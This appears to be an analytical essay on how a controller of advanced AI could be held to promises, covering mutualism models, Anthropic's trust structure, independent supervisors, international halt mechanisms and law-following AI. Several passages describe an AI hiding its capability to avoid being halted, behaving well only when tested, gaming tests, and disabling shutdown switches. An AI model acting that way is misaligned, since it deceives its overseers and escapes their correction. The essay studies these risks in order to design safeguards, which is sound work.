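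Evidence from oil-funded governments, which depend less on their citizens, is mixed. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI, argues that states funded by AI revenue would neglect their people as oil states do. It cites Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and says most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are high-income countries whose governments have spent much of their oil revenue on citizens. A ruler who does not need people's taxes may still share wealth with them, perhaps to prevent unrest or out of concern for them. An all-powerful controller would have no unrest to fear, so its only reason to share would be concern for people.

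### What keeps a partnership good for both sides

The paper on human-AI mutualism works out when an AI would have reason to keep people at least as well off as they were before AI. Mutualism is the biologists' word for a relationship that benefits both partners. In the model, people and AI divide a fixed stock of resources. Without any concern for people, the AI will accept a division that keeps them above their old standard of living only if

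share people need < AI's dependence on people + harm people can do to it

Dependence is the share of its output that the AI would lose without people's cooperation. Harm is what people could destroy if talks broke down, measured as a share of the same output. If AI makes resources five times as productive in people's hands, they need a fifth of the resources to live as well as before. An AI that would lose 30 percent of its output without people is better off giving them that 20 percent than losing their cooperation. If it would lose only 10 percent, it is better off refusing, unless people can also do it enough damage.

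Suppose people could destroy 15 percent of the AI's output. The total would be 25 percent, which is enough to protect them, although the AI would then be better off if people did not exist. If the AI's output grew tenfold and people could still do only the same amount of damage, the 15 percent would shrink to 1.5 percent and the protection would fail.

Meeting the condition makes a good agreement possible but does not ensure one. A strong bargainer might pay people only enough to keep them working, or only as much as they could expect if negotiations failed. Either amount could be less than they had before AI existed.

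Once an AI neither needs nor fears people, they stay as well off as before only if the AI cares about them. In the model, this care is the weight the AI places on human welfare relative to its own goal. The table uses the model's formula to calculate the minimum weight that would keep people as well off as before. Capability means how much the AI can achieve with each unit of resources.

| AI capability | Share of resources people need | Minimum weight on human welfare |
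|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 24% |
| 10 | 20% | 76% |
| 100 | 20% | 97% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 24% |

The exact percentages depend on how one measures welfare and output, but the disagreement is about how much an AI must care about people as it becomes more capable. A more capable AI gives up more of its own goal for every field or power station it leaves to people. If people's needs stay the same, the AI must care about almost nothing else to leave them enough. If technology shrinks their needs as fast as it increases the AI's capability, the AI doesn't have to care more than before. According to the paper, needs will probably shrink only up to a point, because people will always need some land, food and energy. An AI whose goal could be fully satisfied would not need such extreme care either.

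AI systems would also have to keep caring about people as they are copied and modified. A controller would probably run many AI systems, and those that keep more resources for themselves may spread faster. Suppose well-behaved systems leave 20 percent of their resources to people and badly behaved ones leave nothing. If inspectors catch half of the bad systems and confiscate 60 percent of their resources, the expected penalty is 30 percent, and the bad systems die out. If inspectors catch only 30 percent, the expected penalty falls to 18 percent, and the bad systems take over. If the inspectors were AI systems drawn from the same population, the bad systems would take over once they made up more than a third of it.

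### How both sides can lose

In another version of the model, people can still halt the AI's development. Suppose people and the AI now get 5 each, and further progress would raise the total to 30. Both would be better off if people got 10 and the AI got 20. But people expect that once the AI no longer needs them, it will leave them only 2, so they halt development and both sides stay at 5. The AI gets 15 less than it would have under that split because people can't rely on its promise to give them 10.

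If people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, a highly capable AI has a reason to hide its capability. This applies to both well-meaning and selfish AIs, provided that they value continuing to operate and that hiding is easy and hard to detect. People might then let a dangerous system continue because it looked weak. If they discovered that a system had hidden its capability, they still would not know whether it meant them harm.

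Some of the paper's conclusions depend on its assumption that AI will need people less as it becomes more capable, but new kinds of work might keep people useful. The paper also accepts that an AI that needed nothing from people might leave them alone, in which case they would lose nothing. But an AI that wanted more land and energy could outbid people for both without attacking them.

### Whether secure power would make a ruler kinder

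If AI remains a tool, the concern that matters in this model is its controller's. In a very rich world, even slight concern for others might be enough. If a controller could give everyone a comfortable life for a thousandth of its resources, it would have to be almost completely indifferent, or actively hostile, to refuse.

Some people who write about AI safety go further and argue that secure power would make most rulers kinder. Past rulers feared losing power because they and their families could be killed. They took wealth from their subjects to pay for armies and reward supporters, and their advisers hid bad news. A controller with a loyal superintelligence and no rivals would have no such fears or needs, and could get an honest answer to any question. It would also have a long time to reconsider its mistakes. On this view, most people wish others well when doing so requires little sacrifice,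 and the struggle for power makes them behave worse.

Fear is a reasonable explanation of some cruelty, but the security that frees a controller from fear would also remove restraints on its behaviour. Most people behave decently partly because others can criticise them, refuse to cooperate or walk away. A controller could ignore critics and order its AI to flatter it. It might also want admiration as much as other rulers wanted to survive, and wealth would not guarantee that people sincerely admired it.

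Comfort doesn't necessarily lead people to question their beliefs either. *David Althaus's Shortform* suggests that some religious or political fanatics would see giving up their beliefs as the greatest possible evil, and might instead use AI to change the world to fit them. It cites reports that senior officials in Iran ordered the rape of female prisoners to keep them out of heaven. Fear and a need for money don't explain that kind of cruelty, so removing them would not prevent it.

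The contest for power may also favour people of bad character. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), a rough research note, argues that someone willing to seize control of the world is more likely than most to be narcissistic, manipulative or callous. Suppose, hypothetically, that 2 percent of people are dangerously cruel and that each of them is ten times as likely to end up in control as someone who isn't. The chance that the controller is dangerously cruel is then about 17 percent.

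Forethought accepts part of the hopeful argument, because such people often harm others as a means to an end and would have less reason to do so once they had everything they wanted. This doesn't apply to sadism or revenge, where the suffering is itself the aim. Forethought leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one, because people would have trained the AI to be kind, whereas evolution often rewarded selfishness in humans. It notes that this is less reassuring if developers come to train AI mainly to complete tasks.

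Historical evidence cannot show whether secure power improves people, because no past ruler's power was secure. The cruelty of kings and dictators may have come from power itself, from fear of losing it, or from the kind of person who wins it. An experiment could not settle the question either, because it would require giving someone permanent control of the world.

The hopeful argument is strongest for a typical person who already has secure control. It is weaker for someone who has just won a dangerous contest and still feels threatened. That person might make lasting decisions before feeling safe enough to be generous.

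Sharing control would make a cruel outcome less likely. If five people decided by majority and each had an independent 10 percent chance of being cruel, the chance of a cruel majority would be about 1 percent. Their characters would probably not be independent, though, because all five would have won their places in the same contest.

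## Ways to bind the body in charge

A sole controller's interests and character offer only weak protection, so people would need a way to hold the controller to its promises. Two tests help in judging proposed methods. A method passes the independence test if someone the controller cannot overrule has the power to enforce it. It passes the durability test if it keeps working as the controller's AI improves.

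A bank can enforce an ordinary loan because it can go to a court that the borrower doesn't control, and nothing the borrower learns will change that. A promise about advanced AI is harder to enforce. A court that is independent of the controller today might, in five years, be unable to understand the controller's systems or to make anyone carry out its judgments.

### Charters, trusts and the right to sue

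AI companies have tried to bind themselves through company law. In an ordinary company, investors can replace directors who give up too much profit. Boards often also announce social goals, but the legal scholar Roberto Tallarita pointed out in 2024 that nobody can hold them to these goals. Some AI companies have therefore given power over the board to people with no financial stake.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, so its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by its conduct and against its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. It also created a Long-Term Benefit Trust with five trustees. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), written by the company's outside lawyers, describes how the trust would gradually gain the power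 to elect most of the board. Anthropic (2026) says the trustees hold no shares in the company.

Before selling shares to the public, Anthropic set out who can vote on what in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026):

| Holder | Voting power |
|---|---|
| The trust (one Class T share) | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| The seven co-founders (one Class F share) | 50.1 percent of the vote on most other matters, including the remaining directors |
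| Public investors (Class A) | The other 49.9 percent |
| Other employees (Class E) | Limited matters only |
| Business partners such as Amazon and Google (Class N) | None, unless the law requires it |

Public investors therefore usually cannot change the result of a vote. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the founders' share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three of them remaining. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board will then divide into three groups serving three-year terms, a structure companies once used to resist hostile takeovers.

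These rules protect Anthropic's mission from investors fairly well, but it is less clear that they would bind the founders. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks the trustees look better suited to ordinary corporate governance than to AI safety. The trust would pass the independence test only if the employees would side with it against the founders.

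A trust can also lose influence by leaving board seats empty. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that early in October 2026, before the share sale, the trust had the right to fill four of the seven board seats but had left one empty. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and if the two groups had disagreed, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would have broken the tie. The agreement that governs the trust, which loops infers must contain any procedure for dissolving the trust without its consent, is not public, so outsiders cannot tell how secure the trust is.

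The trust is not publicly known to have overruled Anthropic's managers. OpenAI's non-profit board did use its power in November 2023, when it dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. He was back within days, after investors pressed for his return and nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Tallarita attributes the dismissal to safety concerns, although the board's stated reason was that Altman had not been candid with it. Whatever the reason, the board had the legal right to dismiss him but depended on the money and work of people who wanted him back.

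Even when a company clearly abandons its purpose, few people can sue it. Tallarita notes that usually only state attorneys general can enforce the duties of a non-profit's board, and they have too few staff to do it often. Delaware lets stockholders sue a public benefit corporation for failing to balance the interests it must consider. If the company is listed, they must own at least 2 percent of its shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Members of the public harmed by the company's AI cannot bring this kind of suit unless they own enough stock.

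A founder or donor could write a detailed contract that, for example, forbids the company to sell its technology to a for-profit firm. But Tallarita points out that no contract can specify when to dismiss a chief executive or how to judge the character of the next director. The board will always need discretion, so he wants outsiders to have the power to enforce the company's social purpose and a strong incentive to do so. Tan's proposed deposit, which a developer would lose if it deployed without a safety certificate, has some of these features. Tallarita concedes that designing such incentives for AI safety may be impossible.

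All of these devices depend on a state that can enforce its laws. If a company became more powerful than its host state, the state could not enforce a judgment against it, so charters and trusts fail the durability test just when a company gains single-entity control. Until then, they can still influence who runs the company, and perhaps whether it tries to gain such control.

### From watching to stopping

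Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. Evaluators can discover a broken promise, but this deters the body in charge only if someone can act on what they find. Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, also doubt that these evaluators could reassure a rival company or government, because the developers engage them and set the risk thresholds they apply.

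Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, propose turning evaluators into supervisors. They take bank supervision as their model because it has three features that the companies' plans lack:

- The bank cannot stop paying a supervisor who disagrees with it.
- The supervisor can escalate from a question to a warning to an order, and everyone knows the next step in advance.
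- The supervisor can act, for example by freezing a product or blocking a dividend.

Under one proposal, every participating developer would pay into a common fund, and an independent body would use it to employ a team inside each developer. The team would take a concern to a named manager, then to the developer's board and then to the independent body, with a time limit at each stage. The team could stop training runs above a certain size, releases of highly capable models, and the use of autonomous agents outside a closed test environment. The person with this power would not report to the chief executive, and the developer could not dismiss them.

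Financial dependence can ruin an inspection. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions from the energy company Enron and approved its accounts, and both firms collapsed. Independent supervisors sometimes fail too. The Swiss authority FINMA had broad powers and worried about the bank Credit Suisse for years, but it never used its strongest powers. The bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want a supervisor to record its decisions not to act, so that others can review them.

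The proposed measures would come in stages. First, each developer would publish who can stop a dangerous project, who approved each important decision and whether anyone objected. It could do this alone, without slowing down or revealing technical secrets. Developers would then sign contracts giving supervisors the power to stop them, but the contracts would take effect only once enough competitors had signed. Laws would follow, because a developer facing an expensive stop could withdraw from a contract or move its work abroad. Banking in the United States went through similar stages, as New York's banks agreed to inspect one another before the country had a central bank.

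Developers would also publish how long each model takes to build and how long an independent team takes to check it. Suppose a developer finishes a new model every three months, but each review takes five months and the team can do only one at a time. After a year, the developer would have four models and only one finished review. Rosenbacke and colleagues call such a backlog "review debt". Each developer would state in advance which checks must be complete before it moves on.

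Such a delay has already occurred. OpenAI's engineers noticed unauthorised network traffic from AI agents in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. A controller could do a great deal in two months if its AI were improving quickly.

Publication alone fails the independence test, because the developer chooses what to write and nobody can force it to stop development. A supervisor with legal powers passes the test for a private company but might not for a national project, because the same government could run the project and employ the supervisor. Durability is a problem in both cases, because a supervisor can't stop behaviour it doesn't detect, and an advanced AI system might recognise when it was being tested and behave well only then. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that their plan assumes reliable monitoring and shutdown, which others would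 have to provide. Three of them work on tools for the kind of decision review their plan includes, so they have an interest in its adoption.

Disclosing what a controller's unreleased AI can do can also warn people that their other safeguards are about to fail. If the public sees only year-old models, it may still be debating how to restrain a controller after the controller has become too strong to restrain. To be useful, disclosure has to cover the newest internal systems and reach people who can still act on it.

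### Requiring several parties to agree

A project could also require several parties to approve anything dangerous, as some missile crews need two officers to turn their keys together. Suppose three parties share control and each has a 20 percent chance of supporting an abuse of power. If they decide independently, the chance that all three support it is 0.8 percent. The same rule also makes good decisions harder to approve. If each has an 80 percent chance of supporting a useful reform, all three will agree to it only about half the time.

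Besides a vote, each party needs control over something essential to the project, such as its chips, its electricity or part of the cryptographic key that unlocks the model, because a vote alone is not enough to restrain a partner that runs the data centres. This protection weakens if the AI learns to do without one party's contribution. For example, a country that supplied essential chip-making machines would lose its influence once the project's AI could design replacements and robots could build them.

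People outside the project would depend on it less if they had their own AI. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest keeping frontier AI available to many parties and spreading data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries. These measures would help outsiders notice an abuse of power, defend themselves and develop alternatives.

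The controller can cut off anyone who reaches the AI through its servers. Having their own copy of the weights and enough chips to run it would protect people from this, but their copy would become outdated. Suppose the controller produces a better model every six months and releases each one a year later. Everybody else will always be two models behind, which could be too far to resist the controller if progress is fast. Giving everyone the newest weights immediately would solve that problem, but it would also give dangerous abilities to criminals and terrorists.

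### A central body that its members can halt

Multi-sovereign deterrence is a design for an international body that would control most of the computing power used for frontier AI, while its member states kept the means to stop it. The body would gather the most advanced chips at a few monitored sites, develop AI there and let members use it for approved purposes. It could cut off a state that broke the rules from the best models and, in serious cases, from computing power.

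A minority of members could force a pause in AI development if the body wanted to continue. A large minority, perhaps 30 percent, could switch off the body's computers remotely. As a last resort, a single state could attack the data centres, which the members would deliberately put far from cities.

The design borrows from the European Coal and Steel Community, through which France, West Germany and four other countries jointly governed their coal and steel industries after the Second World War. The Community's executive could act quickly, but a council of national ministers could constrain it on important matters and a parliamentary assembly could dismiss it.

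The number of states needed to halt the body makes a large difference. Suppose the body has 20 member states. Each has a 50 percent chance of voting to halt the body if it abuses its power, and a 10 percent chance of doing so by mistake if it has done nothing wrong.

| Votes needed for a halt | Chance of halting a real abuse | Chance of a mistaken halt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 20 | Almost 100% | 88% |
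| 6 of 20 | 98% | 1% |
| 11 of 20 | 41% | Almost 0% |

A 30 percent threshold does well in this example because a halt needs neither a majority nor complete trust in any one state. The figures assume that members judge independently, but real states often vote in blocs. The body could also reward loyal members with better access to AI. It would need 15 loyal members to block a halt under the 30 percent rule, but only ten under majority rule.

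This design comes closer to passing the independence test than any corporate device, because the enforcers have territory, armies and governments of their own. It might still fail the durability test, because the central body would have the most capable AI in the world, which might find a way to disable the switches or defend the data centres. The design therefore limits the body's use of advanced AI to a few purposes, such as safety research and defence. But this limit also relies on the body keeping its word, and AI developed for defence could be very useful for resisting a halt.

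Members might also hesitate to use their power. If hospitals, banks and power grids came to depend on the body's AI, members could harm themselves by switching it off. An attack on a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could start a war, so a threat to attack one might not be credible. As with a ban on superintelligence, better algorithms would force the body to monitor more and more computers. Inspectors would also face the same problem with secret programmes as under a verified agreement between states.

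The hardest step may be setting up a body that smaller countries could switch off, because the United States and China would have to hand over their most valuable chips to it. They would probably agree only if each feared the other's victory more than it valued its own.

### Citizens' assemblies

Governments and companies could design all these checks for their own benefit, so some people want ordinary citizens to decide what the controller should promise. The organisers of a citizens' assembly choose people by lot, give them time to hear from experts, and ask them to agree on recommendations. The members don't need to win elections or please investors, so they may find it easier to think about the long term.

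Landemore and Tang propose an assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and help set the pace of frontier AI, independently of developers and national governments. Like Katzke and Futerman, they see the AI race as a trust dilemma, and they argue that the competitors need assurance rather than a single world power. That assurance requires both verification and a witness everyone believes.

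*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* recommends using a citizens' assembly to decide how much risk society should accept, and later to judge whether institutions acted legitimately. Members usually meet over a long period and lack specialist knowledge, so they would be poorly suited to diagnosing a technical accident. But they could decide beforehand what officials may do in an emergency. For example, they might allow officials to shut down a data centre for two weeks but require a legislative vote for anything longer.

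A worldwide process could take years. In Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore says the best approach, given enough time, would be to hold in-person meetings in as many countries as possible, leading to a global assembly. But she fears there may not be enough time.

A controller could find it hard to choose an assembly's members, but it could easily ignore their advice. The French Citizens' Convention for Climate produced 149 proposals for cutting emissions. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass them on unfiltered, but he immediately rejected three, and his government later weakened many others. An assembly can give a promise legitimacy and make breaking it more embarrassing. To bind a controller, it would need to work with someone who has the power to act, such as a supervisor who must stop a project when it crosses a limit the assembly has set.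 A controller with very persuasive AI might also influence the members through the information they receive.

### AI that refuses unlawful orders

People may be too slow or too weak to restrain a controller that runs superintelligent systems, but the systems themselves might help. Suppose two companies agree to share the profits from advanced AI equally, whichever succeeds. The loser has to worry that the winner's AI will cheat, perhaps by setting up a secret business that pays the winner's shareholders directly. The money would never appear in the winner's accounts, so a court would struggle to recover it. The agreement would be easier to trust if each company's AI refused to break the law and each company could confirm this about the other's.

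*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) examines a proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues to give advanced AI agents a general duty to obey the law. The agents would refuse to act illegally even when doing so would serve the people they worked for. The law already expects this of human agents. If an accountant commits fraud on a client's orders, both are responsible.

Law-following AI would make some abuses of power much harder. If AI replaced the soldiers and officials who might refuse to help a leader cancel an election, law-following AI could refuse in their place. It might refuse more reliably, because a soldier may obey out of fear for their family.

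Training AI to respect the law is difficult, however. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) argues that the threat of punishment will not be enough. An AI system told to make as much money as possible within the law might find loopholes that nobody else would notice. It would have to regard the law as binding, and researchers don't yet know how to make it do so. They would also struggle to confirm that they had succeeded, because AI systems often find ways to do well on a test without having the quality it measures.

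The controller is a different problem, because it can retrain its AI or change the law. In March 1933, the German parliament gave Hitler's government the power to make laws without parliament's consent. An AI system that strictly obeyed German law after that date would have served the dictatorship. *Superintelligence and Law* predicts that AI systems will help produce legal doctrine, which would give a controller another way to influence the rules its AI obeys.

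Law-following AI therefore passes the independence test only if outsiders can inspect the system and prevent unauthorised retraining, and the controller cannot rewrite the law. It is more durable than most devices in one respect, because a more capable system should be better at recognising an illegal order. But if the system only imitates respect for the law, greater capability will make the imitation harder to detect.

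In *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, Leskelä considers how AI systems might prove to one another that they intend to keep a promise. They could let others inspect their designs, but a much more capable system might hide its intentions or change something in its surroundings before the inspection. They could also build an arbitrator together to judge whether each of them was sincere. The arbitrator would have to be far more capable than any system it judged, and its capabilities would have to keep growing as theirs did.

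An arbitrator might work well among several AI systems of similar ability. But if a single entity governed AI, an arbitrator able to judge that entity's AI would itself be the most capable AI in the world. People would then have to trust whoever controlled the arbitrator, so the original problem would remain.

### Promises that last too long

Human institutions drift from their founders' aims because new people take over and interpret those aims in their own way. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that advanced AI could prevent this. An institution could store an exact record of its goals, including AI minds that understood them in detail, and keep copies in many places. AI systems aligned with those goals could then run its affairs. When a new question arose, the institution could restart one of the original minds and ask what the founders would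 have wanted.

Keeping copies of the goals would protect them from damage. Suppose the institution keeps nine copies, each with a 1 percent chance of becoming corrupted in a given year, and repairs them every year to match the majority. The goals would be lost only if at least five copies became corrupted in the same year, which has a probability of about one in 80 million. They would have almost a 99 percent chance of surviving for a million years. A single copy without repairs would have only a 37 percent chance of surviving for a century.

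This calculation assumes that the copies fail independently, so it doesn't cover a flaw they all share. The wider argument also assumes that people can align AI with the chosen goals and that the institution has enough economic and military power to defeat any challenger. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that, if these conditions held, an institution could pursue its goals for millions of years and plausibly for trillions.

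Such an institution could keep a promise from lapsing when the controller's leaders or values change. But it would preserve cruel or mistaken goals equally well. If a British government had been able to fix its values permanently in 1800, it might have kept slavery legal in its colonies and barred women from voting forever, even if its members sincerely believed they were protecting future generations.

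Whether a promise should be permanent depends on how likely later generations are to improve it or ruin it. Suppose the founders have an 80 percent chance of getting the promise right. If nobody can change it, the chance that it is right stays at 80 percent forever. If people can change it, each generation might have a 50 percent chance of correcting a bad promise and a 5 percent chance of spoiling a good one. In the long run, a good promise would then be in force about 91 percent of the time, so allowing changes is better. If the chance of correction is only 10 percent, that figure falls to about 67 percent, and a permanent promise is better.

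KSL reports that Anthropic has planned for the possible disappearance of the trust's special share to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Even without the share, directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit purpose. This flexibility could allow a better arrangement to replace a failing trust, but it could also help people remove a trust that was doing its job.

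One compromise is to make the means of correction more permanent than the rules. For example, the members of a central body might be unable to abolish each other's power to halt it. The limits on AI development, however, would expire every ten years unless a citizens' assembly and most members renewed them. People could then correct a bad limit without giving the body unchecked power. But they would still have to get the permanent part right, and a body that wanted to escape its limits could obstruct their renewal.

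### Agreeing before it is too late

These safeguards are easiest to agree on before anyone knows who will hold power, because each party might need them. Stock exchanges similarly decide, when markets are calm, how large a fall in prices will halt trading.

Some safeguards also take a long time to prepare. Members of a central body could switch off its chips only if manufacturers had already built in the switches, and supervisors need years to hire and train staff and gain experience. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that agreements to share power, and reforms to slow-moving institutions, will be feasible only if people work on them before AI begins to accelerate research dramatically. A superintelligence might later suggest much better rules, but by then its controller could refuse to adopt them.

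People will know more about advanced AI later, so waiting may keep them from making the wrong rules permanent. This justifies delaying permanent decisions about values, but is a poor reason to delay giving outsiders the power to inspect and stop a project. People can relax that power later if it proves unnecessary, but if they wait until the controller is too strong, they can introduce it only with the controller's consent.
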